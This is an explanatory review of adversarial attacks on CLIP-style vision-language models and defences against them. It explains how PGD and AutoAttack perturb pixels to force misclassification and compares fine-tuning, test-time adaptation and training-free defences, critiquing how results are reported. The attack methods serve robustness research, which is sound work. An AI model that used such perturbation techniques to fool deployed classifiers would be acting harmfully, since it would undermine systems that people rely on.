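# Defending CLIP-style vision-language models against adversarial images: training-time, test-time adaptation and training-free methods compared

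## CLIP, adversarial images and the three kinds of defence

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a machine-learning model that matches images with text. OpenAI released it in 2021, and developers have since built similar models. A CLIP-style model can sort images into categories it was never trained to recognise, because the user describes the categories in words. But an attacker can make the model misclassify nearly every image by changing pixels by amounts too small to see. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, found that such changes reduced average accuracy across 16 datasets from 63.6% to 1.0%.

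*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) sorts defences against adversarial images into three groups. Training-time defences train the model on attacked images before it is used. Test-time adaptation adjusts some parameters, usually the text prompts, for each incoming image. Training-free defences leave the parameters unchanged and alter the image or the vector the model computes from it. Published comparisons between these groups often use unequal tests. Understanding why requires knowing how the model classifies images, how an attack works and how much the attacker knows.

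### How CLIP classifies an image

The model consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, its embedding, and a text encoder does the same for a phrase or sentence. Both kinds of embedding have the same length, so one can measure how well a picture and a text agree. The measure is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles, whatever their lengths.

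Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders together from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, without a fixed list of categories. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs. It raised the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lowered that of the more than one billion wrong pairings in the batch.

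Once trained, CLIP can classify images without further training on the dataset in question, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding. The model then picks the class whose embedding is most similar to the image's. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 categories, matching the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples. Bare class names can be ambiguous ("boxer" could mean an athlete or a dog), and Radford and colleagues found that using the template instead raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

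CLIP turns cosine similarities into probabilities by dividing them by a small number, the temperature, and applying the softmax function, which exponentiates each value and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. A typical temperature is 0.01, so a gap of 0.02 between two similarities becomes a gap of 2 before exponentiation. Suppose a photograph of a cat has the similarities in the second column below, and an attacker then shifts two of them slightly.

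| Class text | Cosine, clean image | Probability | Cosine, attacked image | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a cat | 0.27 | 88% | 0.24 | 12% |
| a photo of a dog | 0.25 | 12% | 0.26 | 88% |
| a photo of a car | 0.18 | 0.01% | 0.18 | 0.03% |

The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is CLIP's. A shift of 0.03 in one cosine and 0.01 in another reverses a confident answer.

### How an attack works

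Attackers need a single quantity to push on, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. In the cat example it rises from 0.13 to 2.13. Write x for the image, y for its correct label and δ for the pattern of changes. The attack is then a maximisation:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

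The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, and an ordinary 8-bit image stores each as one of 256 levels, so a budget of 1/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most one level. Papers on CLIP mostly use 1/255 or 4/255. Real attackers are not bound by such a limit, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call it highly artificial as a model of real threats. They defend it as a test because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under looser conditions too.

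How can one level per pixel value do so much damage? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with a linear model. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for CLIP, holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Imagine a classifier whose score for "dog" is a plain weighted sum of them:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, so every change raises the score. The total rise is ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. With ε = 1/255 and n = 150,528, the rise is about 590m. If m is 0.01, the score rises by 5.9, even though no pixel value has changed by more than one level.

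Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all weights had size m, a typical random pattern of +ε and −ε would shift the score by about √n × ε × m, or 1.5m, nearly 400 times less than the attacker's pattern. For the same reason, training with random noise prepares a network poorly for attacks. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network with random noise and another on attacked images. The first misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits, depending on the type of noise, and the second misclassified 17.9%.

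CLIP's image encoder is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks behave almost linearly near an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this claim directly and found evidence against it. An image and its attacked version lay on different linear pieces of the network, and moving in the direction of the attack crossed more of these pieces than moving in a random direction. The weighted-sum example therefore shows how tiny changes can add up in a high-dimensional input, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail.

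The bending also explains why the standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes small steps. In a network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of the fixed weights and gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss. The attacker computes it by working backwards from the loss, through the cosine similarities and the image encoder, to the pixels. But the gradient is reliable only close to the image for which it was computed, so the attacker recomputes it at each step. The attacker then moves every pixel value a small fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, and trims back any value that is outside the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test. "PGD-10" means ten such steps, and many versions start from a random point within the budget.

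Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD can still fail badly, however, and *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces the failures to its fixed step size, which suits some models and not others, and to the cross-entropy loss. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no usable direction. When Croce and Hein divided one model's raw outputs by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, PGD found many more errors. Such a defence scores well because of gradient obfuscation, meaning that the attack receives useless gradients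 and misses errors that are still there.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks without hand tuning. Two are versions of automatic PGD, which halves its step size when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's outputs. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, works without them by submitting altered images and observing the outputs. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers and found lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. However, results labelled AutoAttack may not use all four attacks. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran only the targeted version of automatic PGD.

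### Measuring robustness, and what the attacker knows

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack, so it is meaningful only when reported with the attack and its budget. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) points out that an attack that misses the worst permitted perturbation makes the model look more robust than it is, so measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound.

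Robust accuracy against the worst possible attack cannot exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the image unchanged is within any attack budget. If a table reports higher robust than clean accuracy, the attack was not the worst possible. In a small but clear example, Wang and colleagues report 20.7% clean and 22.4% robust accuracy for their defended model on a dataset of aircraft types.

How strong an attack can be depends on what the attacker knows, and three levels matter for CLIP:

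- **No access to the model.** The attacker computes the perturbation on some other model and hopes that it carries over, or at most sends queries and observes the answers.
- **Access to the bare model.** The attacker has CLIP's weights and gradients but computes the attack as if there were no defence at inference. This is a bare-model attack.
- **Access to the model and its defence.** The attacker designs the attack around the whole system. This is an adaptive attack.

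*AuxBlocks* (2019), a paper on an unrelated defence, lists the same three levels in a table of what the attacker does and does not know. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) adds an intermediate case in which the attacker knows that a detector of attacked images is in place and how it was trained, but does not have the trained detector.

Anyone can reach the middle level with CLIP, because OpenAI published the weights. Carlini and colleagues go further by applying Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defender may keep a secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it through queries. The defence method itself does not meet these conditions. Carlini and colleagues call resisting an attacker who is unaware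 of the defence an "absolute bare-minimum" that does not show how well the defence will hold up later.

This makes results hard to compare between the groups. A training-time defence is part of the deployed model's weights or prompts, so an ordinary PGD attack on that model also attacks the defence. A test-time defence is added on top of the model, so a PGD attack on bare CLIP does not take it into account. Two table rows labelled "PGD, 1/255" may therefore describe tests of very different severity. Switching to AutoAttack does not solve this, since Croce and colleagues note that it was not designed for defences that run an optimisation at inference.

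### Three groups from two criteria

Fu and Zhang group 16 methods by the stage at which the defence operates and by whether any parameters change.

| Group | When the work happens | Do parameters change? | Methods in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-time defence | Before deployment | Yes | Ten, including TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE, which fine-tune the image encoder, and APT, which learns a text prompt |
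| Test-time adaptation | At inference, for each image | Yes | Two: R-TPT, which adjusts the text prompt, and TAPT, which adjusts prompts for both encoders |
| Training-free defence | At inference, for each image | No | Four: TTC, which alters the image, and AOM, CLIPure and COLA, which work on embeddings |

For the second criterion to work, "parameter" must include prompt vectors as well as encoder weights. R-TPT and TAPT leave CLIP's encoders unchanged and update only the prompt, using learnable vectors that replace or extend the words around a class name. If only encoder weights counted as parameters, both methods would be training-free, and APT would fit none of the groups because it tunes its prompt before deployment and also leaves the encoders unchanged.

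Three methods are hard to place in a single group. The first is the test-time counterattack (TTC) from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025). TTC uses gradients, as training does, to find a second perturbation that drives the image's embedding away from where the attack left it. The gradients change only the pixels, not CLIP's weights, so TTC is training-free by the survey's criteria. Fu and Zhang credit the training-free group with "minimal computational overhead", but a method that changes no parameters can still need several backward passes through the encoder for each image.

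Researchers disagree about whether COLA is training-free. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, who introduced it in *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025), call it training-free, as do Fu and Zhang, but Wang and colleagues list it among methods that tune prompts at test time. "Training-free" fits the method better, because COLA changes no prompts or weights. It projects the image's embedding onto the directions that the class texts span, then matches several views of the image with several descriptions of each class so that the total matching cost is lowest. This matching requires a small optimisation for each image. The descriptions may explain why Wang and colleagues classify COLA differently, since a language model writes them to supplement the usual template, but this adds prompts without tuning them.

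*Backdoor as Probe* fits the three groups least well. It presents its method as a test-time defence, and the method does detect and correct suspicious images at inference. Before that, however, the method edits the weights of one layer, using a formula that gives the new weights in a single calculation instead of repeated gradient updates. The formula needs 1,000 ImageNet images and versions of them that Wang and colleagues attacked with ten-step PGD at 1/255. By the survey's two criteria, the edit belongs with the training-time defences and the correction with the training-free ones, so the method is best described as a hybrid. This matters because anyone predicting how a defence will cope with an unfamiliar attack needs to know which attacked images its makers used, and the term "training-free" can suggest that they used none.

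In *Navigating the Trade-off*, Xu and Sun (2025) state nearly the same criteria as Fu and Zhang but use only two groups, one for adversarial fine-tuning and one for training-free and test-time defences. Two groups are enough for the eight papers they chose, because five fine-tune the model, three leave all parameters unchanged, and none tunes prompts at test time. R-TPT would fit neither group, because it changes parameters at inference, whereas the second group by definition leaves them unchanged.

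In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) group defences into three "often overlapping" families: fine-tuning, prompt adaptation, and test-time defences that do not involve prompts. The families differ mostly in what gets changed, so the prompt family contains both APT, which learns one prompt from attacked images, and R-TPT, which works out a new prompt for each image without labels. These two have little in common for someone deciding what to deploy, because APT needs a training set and then runs at normal speed, while R-TPT needs no training set but does extra computation on each image. Su and Balogh's finer division of test-time defences, by whether they act on the image, the prompt or the embedding, is more useful. Their own method, ATAC, acts on the embedding.

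An older scheme from Croce and colleagues, which covers image classifiers in general, would divide the training-free group. It separates static defences, which do nothing special at inference, from two adaptive types: input purification, which changes the image, and model adaptation, which changes the network's parameters or its intermediate activations (the values that pass between its layers). Under that definition, correcting the embedding, as COLA does, probably counts as model adaptation, which would group COLA with R-TPT. Fu and Zhang instead group it with TTC. The two schemes differ on whether an embedding is part of the model or part of the data flowing through it, and neither answer is wrong.

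Fu and Zhang's grouping is the most useful of these for comparing computation and generalisation, because its criteria reflect when a defence needs extra computation and whether it changes the original model. When using it, one should count prompts as parameters and separately record any adversarial data used to build a defence.

### What the survey's results can rank

Fu and Zhang also compare results on nine classification datasets, using CLIP ViT-B/32 (one of the smaller CLIP models) as the base and PGD-10 at 1/255 as the attack. The percentages below are averages of their figures over the nine datasets.

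| Method | Group | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without defence | none | 59.6 | 2.4 |
| FARE | training-time | 46.6 | 17.8 |
| TeCoA | training-time | 33.9 | 21.1 |
| PMG-AFT | training-time | 36.0 | 23.2 |
| AOM | training-free | 56.7 | 34.7 |
| TTC | training-free | 58.6 | 38.7 |
| COLA | training-free | 62.0 | 46.2 |

In these results, the training-free methods do best on both clean and adversarial images. COLA even beats undefended CLIP on clean images, and Fu and Zhang conclude that training-free methods perform better than fine-tuning and have stronger potential for robustness.

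The table cannot be used to rank the three groups because it includes no test-time adaptation methods, even though the survey describes two, R-TPT and TAPT. It lists three training-free methods and three training-time ones, but the training-time methods all fine-tune the encoder, so learned prompts are missing too.

Even the ranking of the two groups that do appear deserves caution. Fu and Zhang give the attack, the number of steps and the budget, but do not state whether the attack took the test-time defences into account. If it targeted only the model without those defences, the fine-tuned models faced a harder test. The table is also not independent evidence for COLA. Its figures for CLIP, TeCoA, PMG-AFT, FARE and COLA match, almost to the last decimal, those that Zhu and colleagues published in the paper introducing COLA. Separate experiments would be unlikely to match so closely, so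 COLA's first place rests on its inventors' own measurements. Fu and Zhang also write that COLA achieves its results "in a more efficient way", but they give no timings.

Results for the same method can also differ greatly between papers. On Food101, a dataset of food images, the survey reports 82.2% clean and 57.8% robust accuracy for TTC. Wang and colleagues used the same type of attack at the same budget on a different CLIP model, ViT-B/16, and obtained 57.5% and 33.2%. These differences of about 25 points are larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring methods in either paper, so the R-TPT result missing from the survey's table can't be taken from another paper.

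Su and Balogh compared methods from all three groups, using PGD-10 at the larger budget of 4/255 on 13 datasets. PMG-AFT, the best of the fine-tuned models, had an average robust accuracy of 9.9%, compared with 19.7% for TTC, 33.1% for R-TPT and 80.9% for Su and Balogh's own training-free method, ATAC. For the three test-time methods, the attack was computed against the bare model, without the defence.

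## Fine-tuning the image encoder on adversarial images

Adversarial fine-tuning continues training the published CLIP model's image encoder on attacked images. The text encoder is unchanged, so the tuned model still classifies by comparing an image with class descriptions, and it needs no extra computation at inference. Developers tune on one dataset and rely on the robustness carrying over to others. Tuning lowers accuracy on unmodified images. The size of this drop depends as much on the training data and the size of the model as on the loss function, and many published comparisons use a small dataset and a small model.

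### One training step

Before training starts, the text encoder embeds a prompt for every class in the training dataset, and these text embeddings stay fixed. Each training step then has three parts:

1. The trainer takes a batch of images, typically 128 or 256, and runs PGD on each one against the encoder as it currently stands.
2. The encoder embeds the attacked images, and the trainer computes a loss from the embeddings.
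3. Gradients of this loss flow back to the encoder's weights, and the optimiser shifts the weights slightly so that the loss falls.

The next batch meets attacks on the updated weights, so the attack keeps pace with the model. Written as one formula, with θ for the encoder's weights, the procedure is a minimisation wrapped around the attacker's maximisation:

minimise over θ: the sum over all training images of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

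Mądry and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers in the same way. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, and training uses short attacks because every attack step needs another pass through the encoder. The original recipe for CLIP used a budget of 1/255 and two steps, compared with the 100 steps common in testing.

### TeCoA: the attacked image against the correct text

If a trainer simply teaches CLIP's image encoder to put attacked images into the right categories, the model loses its zero-shot ability. Xu and Sun attribute this to a broken link between the two encoders: the image embeddings drift away from the text embeddings that they have to match. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, therefore kept the text in the training loss. Their method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), minimises

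L_TeCoA = −log [ exp(cos(φ(x + δ), t_y) / τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(x + δ), tₖ) / τ) ]

Here φ is the image encoder, tₖ is the text embedding of class k, t_y is that of the correct class and τ is the temperature. The loss is the usual cross-entropy over CLIP's class probabilities, computed on the attacked image.

The slope of the loss with respect to a cosine is (p − 1)/τ for the correct class and p/τ for any other, where p is the class's probability. For the attacked cat photograph from the previous section, which CLIP classified as a dog with 88% probability, τ = 0.01 gives slopes of about −88 for "cat", +88 for "dog" and +0.03 for "car". The update therefore pulls the image's embedding towards the cat text and pushes it away from the dog text, while the car text has almost no influence.

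Mao and colleagues reported an average gain in robustness of more than 31 percentage points over plain CLIP, across ImageNet and 15 datasets the model had not trained on. They also tried learning a visual prompt while keeping the weights fixed. Fine-tuning worked better than the visual prompt when the loss included text, and worse when it did not.

If "lynx" is not among the training classes, its text embedding does not appear in the loss, so training can move the cat photograph closer to "lynx" or further away without penalty. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the reason TeCoA loses so much accuracy on datasets other than the one used for tuning.

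### PMG-AFT: staying close to the original model's answers

One remedy is to keep the original CLIP at hand during training. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) introduced PMG-AFT, which adds two terms to TeCoA's loss. In outline:

L_PMG-AFT = L_TeCoA + α · D(p_tuned(x + δ), p_original) + β · D(p_tuned(x + δ), p_tuned(x))

Each p is a list of class probabilities, D measures how far two lists differ, and α and β weight the two terms. The α term uses a frozen copy of CLIP as a teacher. The β term penalises the tuned model when its predictions differ between the attacked and clean versions of an image.

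CLIP's probabilities for the clean cat photograph carry more information than the label "cat" because they also show that a dog is a far more plausible alternative than a car. PMG-AFT is designed to preserve such relations. But the probabilities cover only the training classes, so classes outside that set, such as "lynx", remain unprotected.

### FARE: keeping the embedding where it was

Schlarmann and colleagues dropped both the labels and the text. Their method, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), compares the attacked image's embedding with the one that the original encoder φ₀ gave to the clean image:

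L_FARE = max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

Within each training step, PGD now searches for the perturbation that moves the image's embedding farthest from its original position, rather than one that causes misclassification. The weight update then pulls the embedding back. Because δ = 0 is a permitted perturbation, the same loss also keeps the clean image's embedding near its original position.

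This explains why FARE costs less clean accuracy. If a clean image's embedding barely moves, its similarity to every possible text barely changes, including texts that never appeared in training. Schlarmann and colleagues proved a bound that holds for any text embedding t:

|cos(φ(x), t) − cos(φ₀(x), t)| ≤ 2 ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / ‖φ₀(x)‖

When all the vectors are scaled to length 1, the difference between the two cosines is the dot product of the text vector with the difference between the two image vectors. A dot product with a vector of length 1 cannot exceed the length of the other vector, so the cosines differ by at most the distance between the scaled image vectors. Undoing the scaling adds at most a factor of two to this bound.

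They also measured how far the embeddings had moved, using 500 ImageNet images and encoders tuned at 4/255. On clean images, the average squared distance from the original CLIP embedding was 293 for TeCoA and 48 for FARE. An attack at 4/255 raised these to 335 and 82, compared with 904 for undefended CLIP. TeCoA's embeddings thus change fairly little under attack, but they are already far from CLIP's originals. TeCoA can also change an embedding's length freely, since cosine similarity ignores it. This is harmless for classification but not for chat models that use the embedding directly.

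In their main experiment, they tuned CLIP ViT-L/14, a large model, on ImageNet and measured its accuracy on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. They tested robustness with two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack, each run for 100 steps. The robust figures below are for a test budget of 4/255.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
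| CLIP without defence | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, tuned at 2/255 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 27.0 |
| FARE, tuned at 2/255 | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, tuned at 4/255 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 31.9 |
| FARE, tuned at 4/255 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 32.4 |

Fine-tuning CLIP with TeCoA at 2/255 improved its accuracy on clean ImageNet images but lowered it by 13 points on the other datasets. On a dataset of car models, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 50.1% with TeCoA, but only to 70.5% with FARE. TeCoA's large lead in robustness on ImageNet also disappears on the other datasets because it came from training on ImageNet's labels.

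Training with a larger perturbation budget improves robust accuracy but reduces clean accuracy. Increasing the budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered FARE's clean accuracy on the 13 datasets by 5.9 points and raised its robust accuracy at 4/255 by 11.9 points. For TeCoA, the same change lowered clean accuracy by 5.8 points and raised robust accuracy by 4.9 points.

FARE's half-point lead in the last column means little. Nearly all of it comes from PCAM, a set of tissue images with two classes, on which both models score 50%, the level of chance, even without an attack. Without PCAM, FARE averages 31.0% and TeCoA 30.9%. At the milder test budget of 2/255, FARE has a meaningful lead of 3.6 points (45.9% against 42.3%).

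FARE's bound covers any text, but it protects clean accuracy only if fine-tuning moves the image embedding little, and training enforces that only on images like those in the training set. On EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images very different from those in ImageNet, CLIP classifies 62.6% of images correctly, compared with 18.3% for FARE tuned at 4/255 and 22.5% for TeCoA.

The difference between FARE and TeCoA also appears with other training data. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared eight methods of fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/16 on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. FARE beat TeCoA on ten of the 11 scores for clean images, and TRAG, the paper's new method, beat FARE on ten of the 11.

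### Attention, margins and spread-out texts

Other methods keep the basic training step but change what the loss compares. TGA-ZSR adds a term based on attention maps, which score how well each region of an image matches the class text. An attack can shift the high scores away from the object. The added term penalises this shift, so training guides the encoder's attention map as well as the predicted class.

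*TIMA* (2024) focuses on the margin between classes, which it defines as the image's cosine with the most confusing wrong class minus its cosine with the correct one. The attack raises the cat photograph's margin from −0.02 to +0.02, and the model misclassifies the image because the margin is now positive. Training that moves the classes further apart means the attacker has to change the margin by more to cause an error.

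LAAT, from *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, trains the image encoder using the class texts' embeddings as anchors. Using the embeddings directly worked poorly because they were too similar to one another, so LAAT spreads them out with an expansion algorithm. Similar anchors limit the margin any image can have, because the difference between an image's cosines with two texts can't exceed the distance between the two text vectors when they are scaled to length 1. That distance is 0.45 for two anchors with a cosine of 0.9 and 1.0 for two with a cosine of 0.5.

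However, Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* that spreading the text embeddings apart destroys the original semantic relations between them and so weakens zero-shot classification. In CLIP's original space, "wolf" lies near "husky" because their meanings are related, and a model depends on such relations to handle new classes.

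### UCAT: matching confidence as well as classes

Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) observed in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* that, on most of their datasets, CLIP was more confident about attacked images than about clean ones. This is surprising because an attacked image is further from anything in the training data. They argue that earlier losses could not fully correct this because class probabilities depend only on the gaps between an image's cosine similarities to the class descriptions. If all of these similarities fall by 0.05, the probabilities don't change, even though the image matches every description less well.

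Their method, UCAT (Uncertainty-Calibrated Adversarial fine-Tuning), keeps the absolute level. It turns each cosine into an amount of evidence for that class:

αₖ = exp((cosₖ + 1) / 0.07)

The total of these amounts measures how much the model has to go on. In the case just described, it would fall by about half. The amounts also define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of class probabilities is. A large total makes this distribution narrow, and a small total makes it broad. UCAT then adds a term that pulls the attacked image's distribution towards that of the clean image:

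L_UCAT = L_TeCoA + λ · KL(Dir(α_attacked) ‖ Dir(α_clean))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and depends on their order. Lu and colleagues tested each choice separately. TeCoA's loss alone gave 43.8% clean accuracy and 29.9% robust accuracy under PGD. Adding a comparison of ordinary class probabilities raised these only to about 45% and 30%, while the Dirichlet term raised them to 54.2% and 32.2%. Reversing the order of the two distributions lowered the results to 36.7% and 25.0%, worse than with no extra term.

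The next table gives Lu and colleagues' main comparison, averaged over 16 datasets. They tuned all the models, which are CLIP ViT-B/32, on TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet. The attacks use a budget of 1/255, and "AutoAttack" here means only two automatic PGD attacks.

| Method | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without defence | 64.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| TeCoA | 43.8 | 29.9 | 28.7 |
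| FARE | 53.0 | 12.8 | 2.3 |
| PMG-AFT | 53.7 | 31.6 | 17.9 |
| TGA-ZSR | 49.9 | 31.6 | 30.5 |
| UCAT | 54.2 | 32.2 | 30.6 |

UCAT and TGA-ZSR are almost equally robust under AutoAttack, so UCAT's advantage is its 4.3 points higher clean accuracy. PMG-AFT is nearly as robust as they are under PGD, but its accuracy drops 14 points under AutoAttack, so PGD failed to expose many of its errors. TeCoA, the oldest method and the least accurate on clean images, drops only about one point.

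UCAT does badly on two datasets. Under PGD, it correctly classified 3.0% of EuroSAT's satellite images, compared with 11.9% for TeCoA, and 30.4% of PCAM's tissue images, compared with 46.9%. Lu and colleagues explain that CLIP's own embeddings are poorly organised for such unusual images, so preserving their structure helps little. Part of the PCAM gap may be less meaningful than it looks, since TeCoA's clean accuracy there is again close to 50%.

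### Proxy transfer: a second CLIP as teacher

Fu and colleagues found a teacher that needs no adversarial training. They created adversarial images against CLIP ViT-B/32 and tested them on CLIP models with other architectures, which still classified most of the images correctly. Even at perturbation budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, these models kept at least 75% of their clean accuracy. They call this effect proxy robustness. They do not know its cause and found no comparable effect among conventional image classifiers.

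Their training method uses ViT-B/16 as a frozen proxy P for the target model T, which is ViT-B/32. The attack targets T, the proxy looks at the same attacked image, and the target learns to copy the proxy's answer:

L = KL(p_T(x + δ) ‖ p_P(x + δ))

This loss alone gave high robustness but reduced clean accuracy, so Fu and colleagues split the training into two stages. In a warm-up with a low learning rate, they train the target so that its output on an attacked image matches the proxy's output on the clean one, and they keep a running average of the target's weights. The second stage uses the loss above with a learning rate 1,000 times higher. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data), they reset the weights to the midpoint between the current weights and the warm-up average, which stops the model from drifting too far from the original CLIP.

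The method reached 35.2% robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 1/255 and 57.8% clean accuracy, averaged over TinyImageNet and 15 other datasets. In the same test, PMG-AFT reached 30.0% and 55.2%, and TeCoA reached 27.0% and 47.0%. An adversarially tuned teacher gave worse results than an ordinary one, raising accuracy on TinyImageNet but sharply lowering it on several other datasets.

The PGD figures are too favourable, though, because the attack was evidently weak. CLIP without any defence still classified 17.4% of the attacked images correctly, whereas other researchers' attacks at the same budget left it with about 3%. On STL10, a dataset of ten everyday object types, undefended CLIP kept 67.8% accuracy. Under two automatic PGD attacks from AutoAttack, proxy transfer fell to 11.4% and PMG-AFT to 5.6%. Fu and colleagues did not include TeCoA in this stronger test, although it is the most important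 baseline there because it kept 28.7% under a similar attack in the experiments by Lu and colleagues. Proxy transfer therefore improves on PMG-AFT, but there is no good evidence that it is more robust than TeCoA.

### How far the training recipe moves the results

Many later papers use fine-tuned baselines from a setup like the one in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, which introduced TTC. In it, Xing, Zhao and Sebe fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet with two-step PGD at 1/255 and tested it with PGD-10 at the same budget. They report averages over 16 other datasets.

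| Encoder | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without defence | 61.5 | 2.7 |
| CLIP tuned on clean images | 55.8 | 2.9 |
| TeCoA | 40.3 | 26.5 |
| PMG-AFT | 42.3 | 28.8 |
| FARE | 51.0 | 20.0 |

Tuning on TinyImageNet without any attacks (second row) lowers clean accuracy by 5.7 points, because the model adapts to a narrow dataset. TeCoA lowers it by 21.2 points, so roughly a quarter of that drop may come from the choice of data and the rest from the attacked images and the loss function. On Food101, clean accuracy falls from 83.9% to 64.9% with clean tuning and to 30.0% with TeCoA.

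Training at a larger budget adds little robustness to these models. When Xing and colleagues raised the test budget to 4/255, TeCoA's robust accuracy dropped to 6.5%. Tuning at 4/255 as well raised it only to 10.0% and lowered clean accuracy by another 4.7 points.

TinyImageNet is poorly suited to fine-tuning a model like CLIP because it is small and its images are low-resolution. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes it as 100,000 images in 200 classes, each 64 by 64 pixels. ImageNet has nearly 13 times as many images and five times as many classes. CLIP expects images of 224 by 224 pixels, about 12 times as many pixels, so TinyImageNet's images have to be enlarged and the encoder learns from blurred pictures.

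The next table lists results for ViT-B/32 tuned and attacked at 1/255. The papers use somewhat different datasets and attacks, so gaps of a few points are not meaningful.

| Method | Tuned on | Reported by | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | TinyImageNet | Xing and colleagues | 40.3 | 26.5 |
| TeCoA | TinyImageNet | Lu and colleagues | 43.8 | 28.7–29.9 |
| TeCoA | ImageNet | Lu and colleagues | 56.1 | 37.9–38.6 |
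| TeCoA, original recipe | ImageNet | Schlarmann and colleagues | 50.3 | 38.2 |
| TeCoA, revised recipe | ImageNet | Schlarmann and colleagues | 53.1 | 38.2 |
| FARE | TinyImageNet | Xing and colleagues | 51.0 | 20.0 |
| FARE | TinyImageNet | Lu and colleagues | 53.0 | 2.3–12.8 |
| FARE | ImageNet | Lu and colleagues | 62.8 | 36.7–37.5 |
| FARE | ImageNet | Schlarmann and colleagues | 60.5 | 38.0 |

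The training data makes the largest difference. The clearest evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who tuned the same model on both datasets with the same two-step attack. Moving to ImageNet raised TeCoA's robust accuracy by roughly ten points and its clean accuracy by more than ten. It also made FARE, previously almost useless as a defence, comparable to TeCoA. Their average clean accuracy for FARE tuned on ImageNet is probably about two points too high, because it includes an accuracy of 85.01% on ImageNet itself, which is identical to the Caltech101 figure and far above the undefended model's accuracy. The robust figures do not depend on that entry.

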